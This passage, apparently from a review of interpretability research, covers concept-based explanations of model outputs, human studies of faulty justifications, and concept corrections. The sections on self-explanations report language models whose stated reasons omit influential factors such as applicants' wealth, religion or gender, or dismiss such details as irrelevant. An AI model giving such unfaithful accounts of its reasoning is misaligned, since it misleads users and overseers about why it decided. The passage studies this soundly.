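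## Do justifications of language-model outputs fail in the same ways?

Yin's star classifier uses 12 concepts to choose among six types. A language model picks each token, or piece of text, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Each choice may depend on the topic, the grammar, the tone or a name that appeared three pages earlier, so nobody can write a complete list of the concepts involved.

The usual alternative to a list written in advance is to have a second language model describe what each part of the first one responds to. In an early attempt that Feldhus and Kopf (2025) review in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and another model then used each description to predict when the neuron would be active. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

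The true reasons for an output are also hard to establish. A reader can see that a request is polite, but not whether the politeness changed the reply. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this ground truth inaccessible and test models for self-consistency instead. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates texts from a known causal model, so researchers can change one concept, let the change spread to the concepts that depend on it, and compare an explanation with the resulting change in the output. This gives them a firm reference point for judging explanations, but only for artificial texts.

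Justifications of language-model outputs can come from concepts built into the model, from directions in its activations, or from the model's own words.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. It has eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. No existing concept list was broad enough to train it, so they made one in three steps:

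1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for things like its topic, purpose and tone.
2. They sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that the same language model rated as incoherent. The model named the remaining clusters, and they merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million passages, and it then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

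The final list has about 33,600 content concepts, 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. All the labels are surrogate labels, and the annotator's labels stand in for another model's labels.

A language model acting as judge rated how relevant the labels were to their passages, from 1 to 5. Concepts that came directly from the tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's averaged 2.94. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success because it means the concept is at least minimally present. They report that 95.5% of passages had an average of at least 2. This test is lenient, because a passage whose three labels score 1, 1 and 4 passes even though two of the labels are wrong. The judge's ratings may be a little low, since people rated small samples from the earlier steps about 0.4 points higher. But the judge rated only the labels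 that the annotator had assigned, so the ratings don't show how many concepts the annotator missed.

The labels also apply to whole passages, while the model needs a concept score for every token. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, and training combines the scores $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the hidden tokens $t$ of a passage into

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

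If a passage has three hidden tokens, the scores (0.9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9) both give 0.9, so the model can't learn from the label which token carries the concept. Bird labels such as "white tail" have the same limitation.

### Why an exact sum doesn't make the names correct

For each token, Steerling-8B divides its activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The named part $\hat k$ adds up the named concepts, each as a score multiplied by a learned direction. The unnamed part $\hat u$ does the same for about three times as many concepts that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the total for each possible output token $y$, with weights $W_y$, divides in the same way:

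$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

This division is exact for any choice of concepts, because the model computes the residual as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. Suppose the token "oven" gets a total of 6, with 2 from the concept "baking", 3.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. If someone swapped the names "baking" and "maritime law", the parts would still add up to 6. They would also add up to 6 if the concept directions were random, since the residual would make up the difference.

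Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an explanation causally faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes a concept's value, and semantically faithful if the concept's name also describes what the value represents. Leakage breaks only the second condition. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender.

Training is supposed to make the names meaningful. It rewards concept scores that match the labels, and it randomly blocks the residual so that the model can't rely on it too much. To measure the result, they calculate

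$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

Steerling-8B's named and unnamed concepts together account for an average of 87.6% of its output. The figure doesn't show how much the named concepts explain, because it would be the same if nearly all of the concepts' contribution came from unnamed ones. The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual 1, it gives 91%, although the first two cancel out and the total equals the residual. Removing the residual would automatically raise the figure to 100%, but the model performed worse without it, so its developers kept it.

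The evidence about the names themselves is better. Each concept's direction makes some tokens more likely, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which is encouraging because training doesn't directly reward this match. But a direction that favours words about baking can still score highly in a sentence that has nothing to do with baking.

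A human study tested whether the names make sense to people. Participants saw the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept label, ranked by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that makes up 2% of those passages but 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people first looked at word lists for 100 concepts without seeing the concepts' names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The names on the concept list averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other participants had written and 2.72 for the name of a similar but different concept.

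So the names are about as good as people's own, at least for this small sample. But the word lists came from the annotator's labels, not from Steerling-8B's concept scores. The study supports the concept list as a vocabulary, but a justification can still use a well-chosen word where it doesn't apply.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues found a more direct problem when they pushed the model's activations along the directions of 72 concepts late in the main training run. On average, the target concept appeared more strongly in the text than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), though the writing was worse. But for roughly a third of the concepts, the detector with the same name as the direction scored near zero however hard they pushed. They link this failure to rarity. They also blame the lack of such interventions in training, and added some in a later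 phase.

### Directions that follow the setting instead of the concept

Most language models have no concept layer, so analysts look for concept directions in their activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when the examples of a concept also share another feature.

One of their concepts was grammatical number, with singular subjects such as "The boy" and plural ones such as "The boys". In the training examples, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural ones contained a relative clause, such as "that the father visits". The team then tested the directions on examples with the same correlation, no correlation and the reverse correlation. They did the same for harmful requests, where the misleading feature was whether a request was direct or disguised, for example as role-play.

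| Concept and model | Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Linear classifier | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| | Linear classifier | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

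A detector that responded only to relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The scores in the first row are almost identical, so the "plural" direction tracked sentence structure rather than number. An analyst who tested it only on examples like those in training would have seen 93% accuracy and accepted the name "plural".

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a plural subject adds a vector $a$ to the activations and a relative clause adds a vector $b$. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activations for singular subjects from those for plural ones:

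$$(a + 0.95b) - 0.05b = a + 0.9b.$$

If relative clauses change the activations more than grammatical number does, $b$ dominates the result. Adding examples with the same correlation would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

The same formula may explain why Karlekar and colleagues could steer GPT-2 even on the reversed examples. They used the difference-in-means direction to push the model towards the opposite verb form. After steering, the original form was 0.31 times as likely as the opposite one, on a geometric average. The direction still contains $a$, which is enough to change the verb, although $b$ makes the concept scores inaccurate. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a concept score is accurate.

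The paper's own method, CARE, requires each training example to be labelled with its setting, such as simple or complex sentences. It fits one direction shared by all the settings, plus a correction for each setting that is at right angles to the shared direction. The table shows results for the shared direction alone, which usually kept its accuracy much better than the linear classifier when the correlation was reversed. There were exceptions. For harmful requests in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 44.5%, while the linear classifier's fell from 94.6% to 33.6%. Adding the corrections can also bring the problem back. For grammatical number in Gemma-2B, accuracy on the reversed examples was 68.5% without the corrections and 12.8% with them.

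The researchers deliberately created the 95% correlation, which is extreme. A more ordinary test used 400 prompts from another safety dataset, half of them harmful. The linear classifier trained on Gemma-2B's activations got 65.7% right, and CARE's shared direction got 79.7% right. Both had scored above 90% on data like their training examples. CARE helps only with settings that somebody has thought to label, so an analyst who doesn't suspect that relative clauses matter has no reason to separate the examples that contain them.

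### When the concept has little to do with the next word

Even an accurate concept score may not explain the text, because a model can represent a concept without using it for the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in language models. In one example, a neutral report quotes a toxic remark and the model continues with the word "removed". The model has to recognise the remark as toxic, but the continuation isn't toxic.

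In August 2026 they reported tests on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They approximated part of each network with sparse features, much as an SAE does, and traced which features contributed to a concept score and which to the next token. Then they removed the features that contributed to only one of the two, or to both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
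|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those for the concept score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those for the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those for both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The researchers conclude that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output. For toxicity, the score fell by 60% without changing any next token. An explanation such as "the model wrote this because it detected toxicity" could therefore cite an accurate score that had no effect on the word the model wrote.

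But the mechanism is only partly separate. Removing the shared features lowered both scores the most and often changed the next token. Some of the separation is also built into the test, because Palit and colleagues chose features that contributed to one target and not the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that contributed only to truthfulness had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. A concept that doesn't affect the next token may still affect the sentence that follows.

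### Reasons in the model's own words

A model that writes its own reasons isn't restricted to an analyst's list of concepts, so a gap in such a list can't be why it leaves out a reason. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question to GPT-3.5 about which of two people is better qualified as a nurse. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. With only the candidates' genders swapped, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age, but never gender.

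They turned this comparison into a general test. GPT-4o listed the concepts in a question and edited them one at a time, either by removing a concept or by swapping its value between the people described. The model under test then answered each version 50 times. The effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$ over the edited versions $x'$:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

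The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if the answers don't change. If an edit shifts them from 50/50 to 90/10, it is about 0.37. Matton and colleagues then counted how often the explanations cited each concept as a reason and measured faithfulness as the correlation between these counts and the concepts' effects. They pooled information across questions to get usable estimates from few samples.

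Two of their questions show how far the concepts a model cites can diverge from the concepts that affect its answer. In the first, a rich man is checking the oven for a bake sale and a low-income man is asking for help with measurements. The model must say who is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined". The second is a medical exam question about a young woman who has collapsed.

| Question and model | Concept | Effect on answers | Explanations citing it |
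|---|---|---|---|
| Bake sale, GPT-4o | The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| | What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Bake sale, GPT-3.5 | The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% |
| | What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% |
| Patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| | Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

When the bake-sale question included information about wealth, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Without that information, the actions were just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. The information about wealth had apparently made its answers more cautious. The "undetermined" answer and its explanation were both sensible, but the explanation left out the apparent effect of mentioning wealth.

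On 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank the models. A high score also doesn't rule out a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because it cited the most influential concept, although it almost never mentioned wealth, the second most influential.

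Low effects are harder to interpret, because editing one concept at a time can miss real reasons, as with the stove and the refrigerator. If two symptoms each point to the same diagnosis, the model could fairly cite one that has no measured effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated concepts and suggest editing several at once. This limitation doesn't excuse leaving wealth and mental state out of the explanations, because editing those concepts did change the answers.

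### Unmentioned concepts in newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on seven newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models made decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications for each task. A language model read 30 of the applications and proposed concepts that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the concept and one that removed or reversed it.

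A concept counted as an unmentioned influence if it passed two tests. First, it had to shift decisions consistently in one direction. The difference between the number of applications accepted only in the first version ($D^+$) and the number accepted only in the second ($D^-$) had to be too large to be explained by chance, after correcting for the number of concepts tested. Second, the concept could appear as a stated reason in at most 30% of the cases where the model's decision changed.

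Every model had at least one such influence, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those with formal writing by 4.4. All the gender effects favoured women and all the race effects favoured minorities, although Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other features of the applications may have influenced the direction of these effects.

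These are averages, so they are weak evidence about any one applicant. A model answered each version only once, so some decisions may have changed by chance, and only the imbalance between $D^+$ and $D^-$ is evidence of an influence. For a third of the reported influences, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size includes zero. The test also probably missed some real influences because the corrections were strict, and it can't find a concept that nobody proposed. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain concepts, the test detected 85% of these planted biases.

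Training a model to reason at length before answering didn't seem to help. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which had such training, had as many unmentioned influences as a related model without it. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer than most, partly because its answers often mentioned demographic details. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But the test counts a concept as mentioned even if the answer dismisses it, and Grok's loan decisions described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the detail did affect the decision, dismissing it is worse than leaving it out, because it falsely assures the reader that the detail had no effect.

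*Biases in the Blind Spot* and *Walk the Talk?* both edit the input text without changing the model. *NeuroFaith* (2025) erases a concept cited in the model's explanation from its activations, by subtracting the concept's CAV, and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. This avoids having to write a realistic edited text, but it depends on the CAV representing the intended concept. If a CAV for "harmful request" mostly represents role-play, as some of Karlekar and colleagues' directions seemed to, erasing it tests whether role-play mattered, and the explanation could pass or fail because of a concept the model never mentioned.

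## Can people notice and correct a faulty justification?

Arcuschin and colleagues needed more than a thousand applications per task to find unmentioned concepts, but a user normally sees one output and one explanation. They may like the explanation without getting better at predicting the model or catching its mistakes.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Much of the research with clinicians measures opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews six evaluations of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants across six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases.

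*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured how often explanations misled people. Its 32 participants saw photographs of products with a model's verdict on whether each was defective, then said whether the verdict seemed right and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as misleading if the participant found it helpful but misjudged the verdict, which happened in 3.1% of responses for the paper's own CBM. This figure depends on how often the model is wrong, since people who accept every verdict of an accurate model will rarely be counted as misled.

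Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled exactly how wrong an explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some participants it was shifted to overlap the stretch only partly. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

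| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but at 70% overlap most people had learned almost nothing. People's ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. People who saw faulty explanations apparently couldn't tell how little they had understood.

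These explanations were heatmaps, and nothing in the curves showed that they marked the wrong place. Concepts should be easier to check, because anyone can see whether a bird's chest is striped.

### Do people notice wrong concepts?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In one study, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items and saw at most six concepts per item. The model was right about eight of the ten.

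| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts with the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and neither study found a statistically significant difference overall. The best evidence that concepts help people catch errors comes from the emails that the model misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

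People who could change the concepts left most of the wrong ones uncorrected, changing 22% of them for emails and 33% for sparrows. About a third of these people never changed any. Some of the email "errors" may be matters of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the test items by hand, they initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject right answers. People who could see the sparrow concepts but not change them seemed less likely to accept a correct answer the more concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts showed no such pattern. This result is tentative because the difference between the groups was only just significant, no bird had more than two wrong concepts, and Bogani and colleagues didn't vary concept accuracy systematically.

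The researchers also did not test whether people notice when a reason is missing from the concept list. They removed senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud but wasn't among the model's concepts. In ordinary use, a person would see the address, but the explanation would not mention it.

### Do clinicians do better?

Expertise should make concepts easier to check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's diagnosis alone and then with an added explanation in dermatological terms. Average accuracy, weighting moles and melanomas equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. Both rounds used the same images, so familiarity could account for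 part of the gain. The study also didn't vary whether the explanations were correct.

Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that people may not notice or correct a faulty justification. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians became more accurate overall with a language model's help, but risked giving up a correct answer when they read a citation as supporting the model's wrong one.

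Citations can also expose mistakes. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's false statements as less accurate when citations led to the underlying data than when the explanation was computer code. The citations put the statement next to the data that contradicted it, whereas people had to trace the code line by line. People can similarly check a visible concept such as "striped chest" directly against the evidence, but not a concept that is vaguely defined or whose evidence they can't see.

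### A language model in place of the user

Human studies are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the human with a language model. They explained text classifiers, including one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The test has three steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in most versions, the concepts that matter most for each answer.
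2. In some versions, it also sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without any explanation of them.

If $f$ is the classifier and $\Psi$ is the language model's prediction, the score over $n$ new texts is the share of matches:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)\}.$$

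Withholding explanations in the last step matters, because a concept such as "surgery" could otherwise give away the answer "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, for about $7. The best method for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of patterns that can't cancel each other out. It beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons, but beat treating the network's neurons as concepts in only 53%. Two other common methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did slightly worse than no explanation.

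Explanations made no clear difference when the possible answers had their real names, such as "surgeon", apparently because GPT-4o-mini could do the task itself and assume that the classifier would agree. Explanations helped only when the researchers replaced those names with labels such as "Class_0". A study with human participants who already knew the task well would need the same precaution.

Using language models in place of people lets researchers compare many methods under identical conditions, and two Gemini models ranked the methods similarly. But this agreement doesn't show that people would rank them the same way, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would. For example, people may get bored and skip the end of a long concept list, which a language model won't do.

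ConSim also measures prediction, not error detection. The language model does not have to judge whether a concept is really in the text or whether the classifier's answer is right.

### What happens when people correct the concepts?

The main way to correct faulty concepts in a CBM is a concept intervention, in which a user overwrites a wrong score. Koh and colleagues demonstrated the benefit by automatically replacing the model's scores with true values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the changes.

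Twelve dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a concept bottleneck model that used 22 concepts. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the concept scores, but only 14 of these changed the model's answer. The changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate without making the answers more accurate, which suggests that the model weighed the concepts differently from the clinicians. Clinicians who made changes got 78.6% of the diagnoses right, and those who made none got 78.0%, but twelve people are too few to detect a modest benefit.

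Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from one of two CBMs. One was accurate, and the other misread more hands because it was trained on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. The table shows how often people chose the right move, counting only participants who could change the concepts and had no heatmaps.

| Model | Changed concepts | Could have but didn't |
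|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate | 84.3% | 75.7% |

We would expect this pattern if corrections help mainly when there are errors to correct. However, the groups were tiny, the overall effect of interventions wasn't statistically significant, and people chose whether to make changes.

The same self-selection affects Bogani and colleagues' results. For sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow result is promising, but people who change concepts may look more carefully at the birds.

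### How a side channel can spoil a correction

Even a perfect correction can fail when the input is unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, explain why by comparing plain CBMs with models that represent each concept by a vector, such as the concept embedding model (CEM). For each concept $i$, a CEM computes two vectors from the input $x$, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present:

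$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, c_i^{+}(x) + (1-\hat p_i)\, c_i^{-}(x).$$

Because the vectors depend on the whole input, they also carry information beyond the named concepts. With only a quarter of the usual concepts for the CUB bird photographs, a CEM classified species with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a plain CBM.

The trouble begins with an unfamiliar input, such as a noisy photograph of a kitchen:

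1. During training, the final classifier learns to interpret the vectors that clear photographs produce.
2. The noisy photograph produces vectors unlike those, and the model also fails to detect the stove.
3. A user marks the stove as present. This sets $\hat p_i$ to 1, so the classifier now receives $c_i^{+}(x)$.
4. But the model still computes $c_i^{+}(x)$ from the noisy photograph. The user can correct every other concept too, and the classifier will still receive unfamiliar vectors that may lead it to the wrong answer.

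Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A plain CBM avoids it because a correction replaces the whole score with a fixed value, such as 1 for "present". Once a user has corrected every concept, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the classifier.

To measure the effect, the researchers added random specks to at most 10% of each image's colour values, then set the concepts to their labelled values. The table shows the share of correct answers on CIFAR-10.

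| Model | Concepts corrected | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | None | 80.1% | 32.9% |
| CEM | All | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| Plain CBM | All | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Corrections helped the CEM a great deal, but it remained 15 percentage points less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The plain CBM's two figures had to be identical because its final classifier received the same scores both times, so they don't show that it performs well on noisy images. The "correct" labels for CIFAR-10's 143 concepts may also contain errors, since they came from CLIP, not from people.

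### Turning down the side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, MixCEM, tries to use the side channel only when it is likely to be reliable. It splits each concept vector into a fixed part $\bar c_i$, which is the same for every input, and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's concept prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

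$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.99, $H$ is about 0.08 and 92% of the input-dependent part gets through. At 0.9, 53% gets through, and at 0.5 none does. The method relies on concept predictions becoming less certain on unfamiliar images, which the researchers observed when they added noise to bird photographs.

Suppose the fixed part of "stove: present" adds 2 to the total for "kitchen", the right answer, and the input-dependent part would subtract 3 in a noisy photograph. In a CEM-like model, correcting the stove to "present" would contribute −1, which would lower the total for "kitchen". If MixCEM had originally given the stove a probability of 0.55, it would remove more than 99% of the input-dependent part, and the correction would contribute about 1.98.

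If the model had instead been confidently wrong and given the stove a probability of 0.02, 86% of the harmful part would remain and the correction would contribute about −0.6. The mechanism therefore protects least against confident mistakes, which are the ones a user most needs to correct. MixCEM reduces this risk by calibrating its probabilities after training, so they better reflect how often it is right.

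Training also prepares the model to work without the side channel. It randomly removes input-dependent parts, randomly replaces some concept predictions with their true values, and penalises wrong answers that the model gives when it uses only the true concepts and the fixed parts.

The researchers tested MixCEM on animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual 85 concepts. On clean images, before any corrections, its accuracy was 88.7%, slightly lower than the CEM's 90.1% but much higher than the plain CBM's 76.3%. Noise cut MixCEM's accuracy to 16.7%. Correcting all the available concepts raised it to 83.7% on noisy images and 98.0% on clean ones. MixCEM's lead over the CEM on noisy images peaked at about 48 percentage points.

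Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for corrections. If knowing that a room has a stove is enough to identify kitchens 90% of the time, a model should be right at least 90% of the time after a user correctly marks the stove. On noisy images, MixCEM met or came close to this standard in most tests, which no other model with a side channel did. MixCEM fell short on CIFAR-10, and briefly on photographs of celebrities, probably because the concept labels for both were unreliable.

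### What a correction asks of the user

All these accuracy figures come from automatic corrections that used the dataset's labels. A real user has to know the right value, which is sometimes impossible. If noise hides a bird's chest, a user can't tell whether it is striped, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that MixCEM may then fail to block the poisoning.

People also introduce errors. Bogani and colleagues' participants changed 9% of the correct email concepts and 5% of the correct sparrow concepts. Correct concepts usually outnumber wrong ones, so these small percentages matter. If a fraction $w$ of the concepts is wrong at the start, the changes to emails fix more concepts than they spoil only if

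$$0.22\,w > 0.09\,(1-w),$$

which requires $w$ to be above 29%. For sparrows, the threshold is about 13%. With a more accurate extractor, people's changes would make the concept list worse on balance. This calculation treats every change as a sincere correction, although the instructions also invited people to try changes just to see whether the answer would move. An interface could keep the two apart by offering a separate "what if" mode.

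Checking also takes time. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to keep the task manageable, but the usual list for CUB has 112. At the pace of the participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, checking all 112 would take nearly three minutes per photograph. A user in a hurry will correct a few concepts and stop, but Verghese and colleagues found that correcting only some concepts can make a model with a side channel perform worse than correcting none.

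## Which checks and repairs work without full concept labels?

Checking every concept takes nearly three minutes per photograph, so users can't do it themselves, and developers rarely have enough labels to do it for them. Developers can still check which inputs raise a concept score, how the score changes when part of the input is hidden, which answers are wrong, and how uncertain the model is. Each of these checks catches some faulty explanations but misses others.

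### Does the name fit the score?

A developer can check whether the inputs that score high or low for a concept match its name. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that most of the common ways to score this match are unreliable. Their analysis covers any part of a network that produces a single number, such as a neuron, a concept score in a CBM or an SAE feature.

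The paper's example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate it.

| Proposed name | Activating images that fit the name | Images fitting the name that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

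The first measure, which the paper calls recall, gives "pet" and "animal" the same score. Researchers use it whenever they show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the name fits. Precision, the second measure, can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". The overlap is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either, and only "pet" gets a perfect score on it.

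Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the measures. The missing-labels test takes a good name and deletes a random half of its positive labels, which makes the name too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes the name too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models.

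| Measure | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: the last three in the table, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The others mostly failed on rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a perfect name has an accuracy of 100% and an F1 score of 1. A name with twice as many labels as it should have still has an accuracy of 99.9%, but its F1 score is 0.67.

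The results also depend on how the test inputs are chosen. Correlation passed with random inputs but failed the extra-labels test when half of the inputs were the ones that produced the strongest activations. Choosing inputs this way is a common shortcut for language models.

A measure that passes can expose two kinds of faulty explanation. If a neuron that responds only to pets is named "dog", an explanation of a cat photograph will wrongly include a dog. Naming it "animal" causes an omission instead, because the neuron doesn't respond to a photograph of a monkey and the explanation leaves the animal out. The measure can't show whether the neuron affected the output or whether two explanations conflict. It also needs some labels, though a sample is enough.

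### Does the score respond to the right evidence?

A concept score should change when the evidence for the concept disappears. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, test this without looking inside the model. They used 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The test has three steps:

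1. Divide each photograph into about seven regions and make 50 copies, each with a different set of regions blacked out.
2. Record how far each concept score moves.
3. Train a set of decision trees to predict these movements from the hidden regions, giving more weight to copies that still resemble the original. The trees show which regions each score depends on.

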